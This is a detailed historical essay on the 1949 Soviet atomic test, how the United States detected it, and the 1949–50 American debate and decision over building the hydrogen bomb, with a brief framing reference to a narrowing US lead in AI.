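# The End of the US Atomic Monopoly in 1949, the American Response, and What It Suggests for a Narrowing AI Lead

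## The American atomic monopoly and how it ended

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its own in Kazakhstan. Within a year, President Harry Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, his officials had written NSC-68, a plan for rapid rearmament, and some officials had publicly called for war while the country was still ahead. People who work on AI policy have returned to the episode because the United States leads China in AI, that lead may be shrinking, and 1949 is the obvious case of an American government losing a similar lead.

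### Two kinds of bomb

The bombs of 1945 were fission bombs, which get their energy from splitting heavy nuclei, either uranium-235 or plutonium. When a neutron splits a nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and a few more neutrons, which split other nuclei. In about a millionth of a second, this chain reaction splits enough nuclei to destroy a city. The 1945 bombs yielded tens of kilotons, and one kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.

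A hydrogen bomb instead fuses light nuclei, deuterium and tritium, which are heavy forms of hydrogen. These nuclei repel each other and fuse only at temperatures of many millions of degrees. In 1949 the only device that might produce such heat was a fission bomb, so a country needed one before it could hope to build a hydrogen bomb. The size of the explosion attracted some people to the weapon and horrified others. The first American hydrogen explosion, the "Mike" test of November 1952, yielded 10.4 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* (2009). That is roughly 470 times the yield of the first Soviet bomb.

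In 1949 nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb, then called "the Super". Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the American program, recounts what General James McCormack of the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that September. The weapon might have the force of a million tons of TNT, but no one knew how to reach the necessary temperature and pressure, even with a fission explosion to start the reaction. It looked too heavy for an airplane and would probably have to travel by train or ship. It would also need a lot of tritium, and no reactor then running or planned for plutonium production gave off enough free neutrons to make that much.

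### Who ran American atomic policy

Four bodies mattered most under the president, and the U.S. Congress, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, had created three of them.

The Atomic Energy Commission was a five-member civilian board that the president appointed with the Senate's consent. It owned the production plants and all the fissionable material in the country. It could make bombs only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. In 1949 its chairman was David Lilienthal, and the other members were Sumner Pike, Lewis Strauss, Gordon Dean and Henry Smyth.

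The General Advisory Committee, nine civilians whom the president also appointed, was formally responsible for advising the commission on scientific and technical matters. Its chairman was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The commission also asked the committee policy questions, and in October 1949 it asked whether the country would use a hydrogen bomb if it had one.

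Congress oversaw the commission through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives and was led by Senator Brien McMahon. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and all atomic energy bills went through it. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* repeats a description of the committee as one of the most powerful in congressional history.

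The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services under General Omar Bradley, decided how many bombs the military required. Their role did not come from the 1946 act, although the act did set up a liaison committee between the services and the commission. Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson defended the Chiefs' control over this decision. According to Hewlett and Duncan, he reasoned that the commission was the "producer" of weapons and the military the "consumer", so the commission should not help determine how many were needed.

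Secrecy divided the facts among these bodies. Passing atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States could be punished by death. Lilienthal had to judge military requirements that the Chiefs had not explained to him. McMahon's committee, despite its power, was still asking in September 1949 how many bombs were in the stockpile. When the debate over how to respond to the Soviet test began, many of the participants did not know the relevant figures.

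### The control plan of 1946

The United States once offered to give up its monopoly, on conditions. In March 1946 Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson sent the Secretary of State a report that he and Lilienthal had overseen. It proposed an international authority with enough technical skill of its own to recognize threats as they arose. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness rather than punishment and depended on American and Soviet cooperation.

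Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, and Baruch changed its terms. He wanted violators to face sanctions that no country could veto. He spoke to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union by proposing instead a treaty that would ban the making and use of atomic weapons and, as Smith (1946) cabled from the American embassy in Moscow, "provide for destruction of existing stores".

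The order of steps was at least as hard a problem as the veto, which got most of the attention. According to F. G. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project*, the Americans would reduce their arsenal in stages, each one only after the matching stage of international control was working, while the Soviets wanted the bomb banned before serious negotiation on anything else. The American sequence would have opened the Soviet Union to inspectors while the United States still held bombs, and the Soviet one would have disarmed the United States before anyone had shown that inspection worked. Neither side was willing to take the risk of moving first.

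A better offer probably would not have succeeded, though the evidence is thin. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collects papers from Stalin's files. These show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely, though they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

The commission voted ten to nothing on December 30, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to Kihss's report from the meeting (1946, in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*). The Department of Energy's *International Control* dates the vote a day later, but Kihss filed his report that evening and is the more reliable source. The plan was dead by early 1947, though debate continued into 1948. Meanwhile, the United States kept adding to its arsenal and the Soviet Union continued its all-out effort to build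 a bomb quickly. The American monopoly survived because the talks had failed, and it would last until the Soviet effort succeeded.

### The Soviet test and how Americans found out

The American monopoly ended at seven in the morning, local time, on 29 August 1949, when Soviet scientists set off a plutonium bomb on a tower at the Semipalatinsk test site. Its yield was about 22 kilotons. The design followed Fat Man, the American bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a runaway chain reaction begins. Soviet designers put aside a more advanced design of their own because spies had supplied a great deal of detail on Fat Man, the American bomb was known to work, and Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief in charge of the project, insisted on copying it. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified American records for the National Security Archive, estimates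 that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two.

Soviet leaders did not announce the test. Burr writes that they wanted to keep it secret so as not to give the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work. They did not know that the Americans had any way to detect it.

The United States very nearly had no system for detecting a foreign atomic test. General Dwight Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, gave the air force the job in September 1947. That December an expert panel under Oppenheimer expressed "grave doubts" that the available techniques could pick up a distant test, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*. Northrup and Rock's insider account, published in the CIA's classified journal in 1966, describes an opening request for $30 million that fell to $12 million and then to $6 million. Oppenheimer's committee at the Pentagon's research board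 would pay for collecting radioactive debris and for learning to tell an explosion from an earthquake, but refused to pay for more work on listening for sound waves. So the system running in 1949 consisted largely of weather planes with filter papers.

On 3 September one of those planes, a WB-29 on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska, exposed a filter for three hours at 18,000 feet east of Kamchatka. The filter paper gave 85 counts of radioactivity a minute. The alert threshold was 50, but the air force had recently lowered it from 100, so this reading would not have triggered an alert under the old rule. A second paper from the same plane gave 153. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural causes had explained all the earlier ones.

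Within four days laboratory analysis had found fission products in the samples, but they could have come from either a bomb or a reactor accident. Over the next two weeks special flights from Guam to the North Pole, and across to Britain, collected more than 500 radioactive samples. As the radioactive air moved out over the Atlantic, American officials asked the British to sample it too, although sharing the information risked a technical breach of the 1946 act. The navy also collected contaminated rainwater in Alaska and Washington. On 9 September the director of the CIA gave Truman a memo on "abnormal radio-active contamination" that listed an atomic explosion in Asia as its first hypothesis, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*.

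Meanwhile, on about 16 September, the Pentagon's research board ordered a halt to further spending on the detection program. Its study panel, which had been at work since the spring, happened to report then. The chairman had to be persuaded to withdraw the order.

In September 1949, the evidence for the Soviet test was debris from the explosion. According to Northrup and Rock, analysts also searched the seismic and acoustic records at the time but found no trace of the explosion, so they could not fix its exact place, time or yield. Someone later rechecked the acoustic records and found weak signals at two stations, which narrowed down all three. The popular claim that monitoring stations picked up seismic signals typical of an underground test, repeated in RallyPoint's *Truman reveals Soviet Union is now a nuclear power* and on other pages, is therefore wrong about the signals. It is also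 wrong about the type of test, because the bomb stood on a tower.

William Webster, Johnson's deputy for atomic energy, worried that people would not believe the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb, because the conclusion depended on specialists' interpretation of indirect evidence. He proposed that a panel of eminent scientists check it. Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, chaired the panel. Oppenheimer, Robert Bacher, a former member of the commission, and Admiral William Parsons also served. They met on 19 September at the air force's detection headquarters, questioned the people who had done the analysis, and heard from a British delegation. Samples from across much of the northern hemisphere matched in composition and age, which pointed to a single large fission reaction. The panel unanimously found the evidence "consistent with" the explosion of an atomic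 bomb.

Johnson had not accepted the evidence. When Webster told him that 95 percent of the experts did, he sided with the other 5 percent. Truman was not certain either, and when Lilienthal flew in on 20 September to urge an announcement, the president wanted to wait because Britain had just devalued the pound, strikes threatened at home, and the UN General Assembly was in session. The argument against waiting was that about three hundred people already knew. Northrup and Rock write that a news leak forced the announcement within the hour. But Hewlett and Duncan show that Truman had told McMahon the day before that he would make the announcement on Friday the 23rd, so a leak can at most have determined the hour.

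The *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (Truman, 1949) was short and calm. It referred to "an atomic explosion" and avoided the word "bomb". Truman said that other nations' development of atomic energy "was to be expected", and reminded readers that he and the British and Canadian prime ministers had declared in 1945 that no single nation could keep a monopoly. Most newspapers also responded calmly, though they noted that the Soviets were about two years ahead of the forecasts.

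McMahon's committee was less calm. Members wanted to know why the country had been caught by surprise, and there was vague talk of military reprisals. When a thunderclap shook the room during the briefing, someone called out, "My God, that must be Number Two!"

### What ended and what did not

The United States lost its atomic monopoly in August 1949 but kept its superiority, with more and better weapons than the Soviet Union. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs even at the end of 1951. Much of the argument that followed was about how long American superiority would last and what it was good for.

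Talk of striking while ahead covers two different ideas. A country launches a preemptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to attack, for instance when enemy bombers are fueling. It starts a preventive war because it expects the balance of power to worsen and would rather fight now, even if the rival has no plan to attack. A vanishing lead is an argument for preventive war, but it has little bearing on preemption, which depends on whether an enemy attack appears imminent.

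| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 3 September 1949 | An American weather plane collects debris from the test |
| 19 September 1949 | The Bush panel reviews the evidence |
| 23 September 1949 | Truman announces the Soviet explosion |
| 5 October 1949 | Strauss sends Lilienthal a memo urging work on the hydrogen bomb |
| 19 October 1949 | Truman approves a larger production program for fission bombs |
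| 28–30 October 1949 | The General Advisory Committee meets and advises against a high-priority hydrogen bomb program |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman publicly directs the commission to work on the hydrogen bomb |
| Early February 1950 | News breaks in London that the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed atomic secrets to the Soviets |
| March 1950 | Truman gives hydrogen bomb research the highest priority |
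| 14 April 1950 | Date of NSC-68, the paper calling for rapid rearmament |
| June 1950 | The Korean War begins |
| 1 November 1952 | The United States explodes its first hydrogen device, "Mike" |
| August 1953 | The Soviet Union announces a thermonuclear explosion |
| November 1955 | The Soviet Union carries out its first major hydrogen bomb test |

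## Whether to build the hydrogen bomb: the two cases and Truman's decision

Everyone with a say in American atomic policy wanted to respond to the Soviet test. Truman approved a larger production program for fission bombs on 19 October 1949, and the scientists who would soon oppose the hydrogen bomb wanted more of them too. The government was divided that autumn over whether more fission bombs would be enough.

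### How the idea reached the White House

Lewis Strauss was the first official to recommend the hydrogen bomb in writing. In a memo drafted a week after Truman's announcement, he reasoned that the United States had enjoyed absolute superiority until 23 September and now had only a relative advantage, which would surely shrink. He wanted to restore the absolute advantage and thought only a "quantum jump" in weapons could do it. In *The New York Review of Books* (1982), the former White House adviser McGeorge Bundy quotes Strauss as calling for an effort that would take, if necessary, as much money and talent as the first atomic bombs had.

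Strauss did not expect to persuade most of his fellow commissioners. Hewlett and Duncan recount that the commission spent its 5 October meeting on construction schedules, so Strauss sent Lilienthal the memo afterwards. The same day he had lunch with Admiral Sidney Souers, executive secretary of the National Security Council, and asked whether the president knew that such a weapon might be possible. Souers did not think so, and he later found that Truman seemed to know nothing about it, was interested at once, and wanted Strauss to force the issue up to the White House quickly.

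Scientists at Berkeley took up the idea separately the next day. Wendell Latimer, the dean of chemistry, told the physicist Ernest Lawrence that the Soviets would try to leap ahead with a hydrogen bomb because they were behind in fission bombs. Lawrence and his colleague Luis Alvarez flew to Los Alamos to see Edward Teller, who had worked on the problem since 1942. They found that the theorists there were far from knowing whether the weapon could work and were waiting for a computer that John von Neumann was still building. Teller suggested that Lawrence and Alvarez press the commission for a new kind of reactor that could make the tritium, since work on that could start immediately.

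By 10 October they were in Washington having lunch with Senator McMahon, who needed little convincing. Lilienthal also met them, and later recorded how distasteful he found their enthusiasm for a single weapon that could devastate a vast area.

Oppenheimer watched this with some alarm. On 21 October he wrote to James Conant, the president of Harvard and a fellow member of the General Advisory Committee, that he was not sure "the miserable thing" would work or could "be gotten to a target except by ox cart". He was more troubled that congressmen and military officers had seized on the weapon as the answer to the Soviet advance. But he still thought it "would be folly to oppose exploration of this weapon". Nine days later he signed a report that recommended against developing it.

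### The case for building

The advocates assumed that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb and would try to. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York summarizes their conclusion that if the United States went without the weapon, it would at best be choosing to become a second-class power and at worst be surrendering.

In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* of 25 November 1949, Strauss argued that the country "must be as completely armed as any possible enemy", and so should not give up any weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to have. He put the chance of success at better than 50-50 and thought about two years might be enough. Because the idea was more than six years old, he thought a Soviet project might already be "well along to completion". He also doubted that moral arguments would dissuade "a government of atheists" from building the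 bomb.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) had sent Louis Johnson their own conclusions two days earlier. They called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon while the United States did not, and added that American restraint would not stop anyone else from developing it. They wanted to find out whether a thermonuclear explosion was feasible, because defense planning depended on the answer. A working bomb might deter war and would be the most powerful offensive weapon known. In the Chiefs' view, these considerations "decisively outweigh" any social, psychological or moral objections.

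In January 1950 the Chiefs responded to the scientists' military arguments in a second paper. In a passage quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, they wrote that the bomb "would improve our defense in its broadest sense", since it could be used for attack, deterrence and retaliation, and also against enemy forces in the field. According to Bundy, the Chiefs wanted a clear determination to be second to none, but were not asking for a crash program, an urgent effort in which cost comes second.

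McMahon made the longest case. His letter of November 1949, which the State Department later published as *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, runs to about five thousand words and goes through the opponents' arguments one at a time. He calculated that a hydrogen bomb that destroyed 150 square miles would replace about 23 fission bombs, and one that destroyed 1,000 square miles would replace about 143. Developing it would cost $200 million to $300 million, less than a sixth of the cost of the wartime project. The bomb could miss its target by ten miles and still destroy it. One estimate put its weight within a B-36 bomber's capacity, although General McCormack had doubted in September that an airplane could carry it.

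Teller's argument was more modest and in some ways harder to answer. He told McMahon that nobody could judge the military significance of thermonuclear weapons without first learning more about them.

### The choice as a two-by-two table

Each country could build the hydrogen bomb or abstain, which gives four possible outcomes. The advocates did not draw up a table, but their papers imply roughly this ranking of the outcomes for the United States, with 1 as the best:

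| | The Soviet Union builds | The Soviet Union abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States builds** | 3: both countries have the bomb | 1: only the United States has it |
| **The United States abstains** | 4: only the Soviet Union has it | 2: neither country has it |

The advocates clearly ranked a Soviet monopoly as the worst outcome. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* of April 1950 stated that if the Soviets got the weapon first, the risk of attack or of much greater Soviet pressure on the non-communist world would rise sharply. If the Americans got it first, they could for a time put more pressure on the Soviets. The ranking of the two middle outcomes, in which both countries or neither had the weapon, is an inference. McMahon wrote that almost nothing could be worse than the existing arms race, and he would have given up the weapon in return for enforceable international control,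 so he probably preferred neither country having it to both having it.

On this ranking, the United States does better by building in both columns. If the Soviets build, it gets its third-best outcome by building and its worst by abstaining. If the Soviets abstain, it gets its best outcome by building and its second-best by abstaining. An American president can therefore decide without knowing what Stalin will do. Swapping the second- and third-ranked outcomes would not change this.

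If Soviet leaders ranked the outcomes the same way from their own side, they would build the hydrogen bomb too. Both countries would then get their third choice, in which both have the bomb, although both would have preferred their second, in which neither does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The conclusion that the United States should build the hydrogen bomb whatever the Soviets do depends on two judgments. The first is that it is better for both countries to have the bomb than for only the Soviets to have it, and the second is that it is better for only the United States to have it than for neither to. Someone who accepts only the first would want the United States to build if the Soviets build and abstain if they abstain, and so has to estimate the probability, *p*, that the Soviets will build.

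Let *p* be the chance of a Soviet bomb. Let *L* be how much worse a Soviet monopoly is than both countries having the bomb, and *G* how much better it is for neither country to have the bomb than for the United States to have it alone. Building is the better bet when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, which means when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* is nine times as large as *G*, that threshold is one in ten. So a person who sincerely preferred a world without hydrogen bombs could still favor building one, even if they thought a Soviet bomb was fairly unlikely.

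All of this assumes that the American choice would not affect the Soviet one. If American restraint would have led to Soviet restraint, the choice was between neither country having the bomb and both having it, and abstaining looks much better. Several members of the General Advisory Committee hoped for something like this.

### The General Advisory Committee's report

The committee met in Washington from 28 to 30 October. Eight of its nine members attended; the chemist Glenn Seaborg was in Sweden. George Kennan, the State Department's expert on the Soviet Union, spoke to them about the state of the world, and the physicist Hans Bethe spoke about whether the weapon could work. Bethe had recently turned down Teller's invitation to work on it because he had concluded that even the winners of a war with such weapons would have a world not worth preserving. General Bradley told the committee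 that the weapon's main advantage would be psychological.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) began its report by asking for more atomic weapons, so these scientists were evidently not trying to get the United States out of the atomic arms race. They were not satisfied with the existing production of fissionable material. They wanted urgent studies of new plants and did not want projects dismissed because they were expensive. They called for more work on tactical atomic weapons, for use on the battlefield, and for a reactor that would produce spare neutrons. They also strongly favored work on "boosters", which would use tritium in fission bombs, provided the 1951 tests went well.

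None of the eight would endorse a high-priority program for the hydrogen bomb. Their technical objection was that the work could not proceed in cheap, conclusive steps. Theorists still had to reduce very large uncertainties, engineers had to turn the theory into designs, and reactors had to make the tritium. Even then, only exploding the device would show whether it worked, and a workable design might take many such tests.

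Yet the committee was advising against a weapon that it thought could probably be built. It wrote that an "imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Advocates gave similar odds. Strauss used the same figure in November, and Teller put the chances at better than 50 percent when he briefed McMahon at Los Alamos that month. Views on timing differed more. McMahon hoped for early 1952, while the commissioners thought three years was probably the minimum.

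Its main reason was that only the means of delivery limited the size of the explosion, since adding cheap deuterium would make it bigger once the reaction started. The members expected a bomb delivered by air to have hundreds of times the explosive effect of existing fission bombs and to damage hundreds of square miles. Nobody could use it only against military targets. All eight hoped the world could avoid the weapon and thought an all-out effort to develop it would be wrong "at the present moment".

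The eight members who attended were unanimous. Seaborg, who was absent, had written to Oppenheimer two weeks earlier that he would need to hear good arguments before he could bring himself to recommend against the program. Hewlett and Duncan could not establish whether Oppenheimer discussed the letter with the others.

The eight then disagreed about what the United States should promise. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others wanted to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They called it a potential "weapon of genocide", thought it should never be produced, and saw a chance of "providing by example some limitations on the totality of war". They argued that if the Soviets built one anyway and used it, the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for a reprisal. The six therefore rejected both judgments behind the case for building, and thought the country would be better off abstaining even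 if the Soviets went ahead.

Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, and the physicist Isidor Rabi used even stronger moral language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they proposed that the president invite other nations to pledge not to develop it. According to the main report, the minority wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response. Fermi and Rabi did not specify what should happen if Moscow refused, but Hewlett and Duncan presume that they would have reluctantly favored development.

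Their pledge did not require inspectors. A country could not be confident that its hydrogen bomb worked until it had tested one, and Fermi and Rabi thought it "highly probable" that other countries could detect a test from a distance. The United States had just detected a much smaller explosion that way. If the Soviets broke the pledge, the Americans would probably find out at the first test and would still have their fission bombs to deter an attack. Bundy later developed the idea into a proposal for a ban on thermonuclear tests.

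### How each side answered the other

McMahon thought the opponents contradicted themselves by calling the hydrogen bomb a wholly new order of weapon while doubting that it had much military value. If it would accomplish no more than existing bombs, he asked, why single it out? But the two claims are compatible, because a weapon can kill far more civilians without helping to win a war if the other side has few targets large enough to need it. McMahon himself put Moscow at about 120 square miles and Leningrad at about 110, and he reported the opponents' view that the Soviet Union had scarcely more than two or three such targets.

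The commissioners also agreed, in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), that by 1956 hydrogen bombs might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy, compared with putting the effort into fission bombs. One reason was that a reactor making tritium would make less plutonium. McMahon replied that nobody would build the extra reactors quickly without a hydrogen bomb program to spur them on. He also listed other possible targets, including fleets, armies in the field, oil fields and submarine pens.

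McMahon's best military argument was about time. A country with a half-dozen hydrogen bombs could use them on the enemy's largest industrial areas, which would free hundreds of fission bombs to strike air and sea bases at once. The enemy would then have much less left to retaliate with. This would be a large advantage, but mainly for the side that attacks first. McMahon himself described "an attacker", and his argument explains the danger of a Soviet monopoly better than it explains what the United States would do with the weapon.

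Both sides knew that American cities were exposed. The commissioners noted that a ship could carry a hydrogen bomb too large for any airplane, and that this might make the United States more vulnerable than the Soviet Union. McMahon imagined a merchant ship under a Dominican flag bringing one into New York harbor. The opponents saw this danger as a reason not to start a race in such weapons, while McMahon saw it as a reason to expect that the Soviets had already started one. An American hydrogen bomb could not stop the ship. The United States could only use it to threaten retaliation, and the two sides disagreed about whether fission bombs already made that threat strong enough.

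McMahon saw no moral line between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. He pointed to the wartime fire raid on Tokyo, which by his figures had killed more people than the Hiroshima bomb. He also argued that a city's inhabitants could be warned and given time to leave. The committee answered that a commander with a fission bomb can at least choose a military target of suitable size, while a weapon that destroys hundreds of square miles leaves little choice. McMahon was right that this objection also counts against using fission bombs on cities. Some opponents seem to have recognized this, since both the committee and Lilienthal wanted to put more effort into tactical weapons.

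The opponents were weakest on how the Soviets would respond. Oppenheimer told Alvarez over lunch during the October meeting that an American program would probably cause the Soviets to start one. Even if he was right, American restraint might not have prevented a Soviet program. The Joint Chiefs thought it would not, and Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, agreed after talking to both Oppenheimer and Conant. Acheson's advisers were unanimous that the government had to assume the Soviets were going ahead. Bundy, who became a friend of Oppenheimer's and generally admired his judgment, writes that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for hoping that Moscow would follow an American example of restraint.

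The committee had also written that it was "by no means certain" that the Soviets would produce a hydrogen bomb within a decade. McMahon noted that some of the same scientists had been saying since 1945 that the Soviets would soon get the atomic bomb, and had been right. He found it odd that they were so relaxed now, just after American intelligence had missed the date of the first Soviet bomb by, in his count, three years.

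The pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed did not depend on Soviet goodwill in the same way, and McMahon attacked it differently. He objected that the United States had insisted on strict international controls since 1946 and would now be relying on "a mere paper pledge". He had also heard that distant instruments would not register the tritium and deuterium from a test. He conceded that the blast of a full-sized bomb could hardly go unnoticed, and the commissioners, including Strauss and Dean, believed that the United States could detect a first Soviet test. A smaller experiment might have been harder to tell from an ordinary fission test. McMahon's better objection was that the Soviets might be far ahead by the time they tested, and detecting the test would not help the Americans catch up. How serious that was depended on how long catching up would take and whether the fission stockpile could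 protect the country in the meantime. McMahon and the committee disagreed about the stockpile.

The commissioners debated which mistake would be easier to undo. Henry Smyth opposed the bomb but wanted to be able to review the decision early. He thought a decision not to build was a gesture of good faith and would be easier to reverse than a full-speed program. Strauss worried that if the United States renounced the bomb publicly and later changed its mind, the reversal might look like a declaration of hostile intent at a delicate moment. Gordon Dean added that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and might shake the confidence of America's allies in Western Europe. He preferred to approach Moscow in secret and go ahead with the bomb only if that failed.

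Lilienthal worried less about the weapon itself than about what relying on it would do to the country. Americans already believed that a stockpile of atomic bombs was a relatively cheap and easy way to be safe, and he thought a hydrogen bomb would start "another costly cycle of misconception and illusion" and persuade much of the world that the United States had given up on peace. According to Bundy, Conant held a tougher version of the same view. He thought the crash program would distract from conscription and conventional forces, which the country really needed now that its monopoly was gone. McMahon replied that the United States lacked the manpower to invade and occupy the Soviet Union, so it had to rely on strategic bombing.

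Kennan went furthest in questioning what the bombs were for. Like Conant, he thought that using atomic weapons no longer made sense once the Soviets had them, and he wrote a long paper arguing for a policy close to what people now call "no first use". If the United States would never use such weapons first, it had less reason to want the largest possible one. The argument may have deserved a serious reply, but it never got one because the paper reached Acheson only after Truman had decided. Kennan also had very little information. Bundy writes that Kennan never knew or asked how many fission bombs the United States had.

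### The decision of 31 January 1950

On 9 November the five commissioners told the president that they could not agree. Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb "at this time". Dean and Strauss recommended secret talks with the Soviets on the control of all weapons of mass destruction. If the talks failed or looked impractical, they recommended developing the bomb, provided the military agreed. In a letter two weeks later, Strauss asked for development at the highest priority and did not mention talks.

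On 18 November Truman gave the question to a special committee of three: Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal. Lilienthal opposed the bomb and had already submitted his resignation, while Johnson wanted it and resented civilian involvement in military planning. According to Bundy, their first meeting was so stormy that Acheson did not call another until he had negotiated with each man separately. The staff work went slowly because the commission's representatives wanted to know what the military would do with the weapon, and the Pentagon took a long time to tell them.

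Meanwhile, Truman was trying to keep the subject secret. Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado had mentioned the weapon on television on 1 November, but officials in Washington didn't notice until the *Washington Post* ran a story on the 18th. A week later, Truman called in McMahon and the attorney general and told them to stop the leaks. Well-informed newspaper columns began to appear anyway in mid-January, and he decided to act before a public debate forced him to.

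By then Truman had more or less decided. Secretary Johnson had sent the Chiefs' views straight to the White House, and by 19 January Truman had concluded that they "made good sense". Bundy's essay identifies the paper that persuaded him by quoting two sentences that appear in the Chiefs' November memo, but Johnson probably sent their longer January memo. Either way, Truman had heard from the military before the committee he had appointed to weigh the question reported.

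Acheson looked for a recommendation that all three men could sign. To satisfy Johnson, he removed a paragraph that explicitly deferred the decision on development. He also added a general review of foreign and military policy for Lilienthal, which became NSC-68. Lilienthal had hoped to use such a review to block immediate action, but Acheson let the review and the action go forward together.

The three men met Truman on 31 January for seven minutes. Lilienthal began to explain his misgivings, but Truman cut him short and asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice. We'll go ahead." This account comes from Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson soon afterwards, so the wording may not be exact. Truman approved the two-page recommendation without reading the analysis behind it.

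Truman asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, but not whether they would. Their ability to build it settles the matter if a Soviet monopoly would be so bad that even a modest chance of one outweighs everything else. Anyone who takes Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge seriously needs to know more, because Fermi and Rabi never doubted that the Soviets could build the weapon and wanted to give them a reason not to. Bundy found no evidence that Acheson ever studied the proposal, and the special committee's staff produced no analysis of it.

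### How much Truman decided

The public statement was deliberately low-key. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman announced that he had directed the commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. The *New York Times*, however, reported under a four-column headline that he had ordered the hydrogen bomb built.

The newspaper's report went beyond Truman's written order. In his letter to Lilienthal of the same day, in the *Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, Truman told the commission to find out whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, but he did not order production. The commission and the Defense Department were to decide together how large and how fast the effort should be.

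Warner Schilling, a political scientist at Columbia University, based his interpretation of the episode on this gap. In his 1961 article, *The H-Bomb Decision: How to Decide Without Actually Choosing*, he argued that Truman took the smallest step that would keep his options open. If Truman ordered research, he could still negotiate and decide later whether to produce the weapon. If he renounced it, he might lose years he could not get back. Each of the three advisers could also accept the order as consistent with at least part of what he wanted.

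There is good support for this, since the special committee itself distinguished research from production. In a paper quoted at the start of NSC-68, the committee asked whether a program to determine feasibility "prejudges the more fundamental decisions". The Joint Chiefs had also put feasibility first.

But the option to stop was probably weaker than it looked on paper. The General Advisory Committee had warned that nobody could establish feasibility without building and exploding the essential parts of the weapon, so by the time the United States knew a hydrogen bomb was feasible, it would nearly have one. Bundy writes that Acheson expected a successful demonstration to lead promptly to production, and it was Acheson who removed the paragraph that would have explicitly kept the production decision open. Schilling is persuasive about how the decision looked to the men who made it, but it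 is harder to believe that any of them expected the United States to test the weapon successfully and then not produce it.

### Fuchs and the order of 10 March

The limited order lasted less than six weeks. On 27 January, four days before the meeting with Truman, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos during the war as a member of the British mission, had confessed in Britain to passing atomic secrets to the Soviets. His confession became public within days of the president's announcement.

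Fuchs's confession is very unlikely to have contributed to the January decision, though people sometimes give it as a reason. Truman had been leaning toward the Chiefs' position since at least 19 January, and Bundy judges that the confession came too late to influence him. Bundy adds that it would have mattered a great deal if Truman had been leaning the other way.

The confession more plausibly influenced what happened next. The Chiefs had not asked for a crash program in January, but they now recommended "immediate implementation of all-out development of hydrogen bombs" and the means to produce and deliver them. In March the special committee sent Truman a second report, which appears in the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*. On 10 March Truman secretly gave the program the highest priority. Bundy thinks this removed any doubt about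 what the January decision had meant.

The technical prospects had not improved in the meantime, and Truman described everything about the hydrogen bomb as "still in the realm of the uncertain". But officials now had to assume that Soviet scientists knew whatever Fuchs had known about American thermonuclear work, which probably explains the new urgency better than any technical development does.

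### The design that did not work

The hydrogen bomb design under debate would not have worked. A fission bomb was supposed to ignite a mixture of deuterium and tritium, which fuses more easily than deuterium alone. The heat from that reaction would then ignite one end of a long cylinder of pure deuterium, and fusion would spread down its length. If it did, a longer cylinder would produce a larger explosion, which is why the committee thought the weapon's power had no limit.

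The problem was keeping the deuterium burning, which required it to produce heat faster than it lost it. In August 1950, five months after Truman's order, Los Alamos scientists still did not know whether the burning would spread down the cylinder of deuterium or how much tritium it would take to start it, according to *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950). They could not tell whether any thermonuclear weapon was "feasible or economically sensible". Calculations that year by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues were discouraging about both the spread of the burning and the amount of tritium needed.

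Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different approach. They would use the radiation from a fission bomb to squeeze a separate mass of fusion fuel before it ignited, instead of trying to light uncompressed fuel at one end. In dense fuel the nuclei collide much more often, so the fuel can burn before it cools or flies apart. The United States tested a device of this kind, "Mike", in November 1952.

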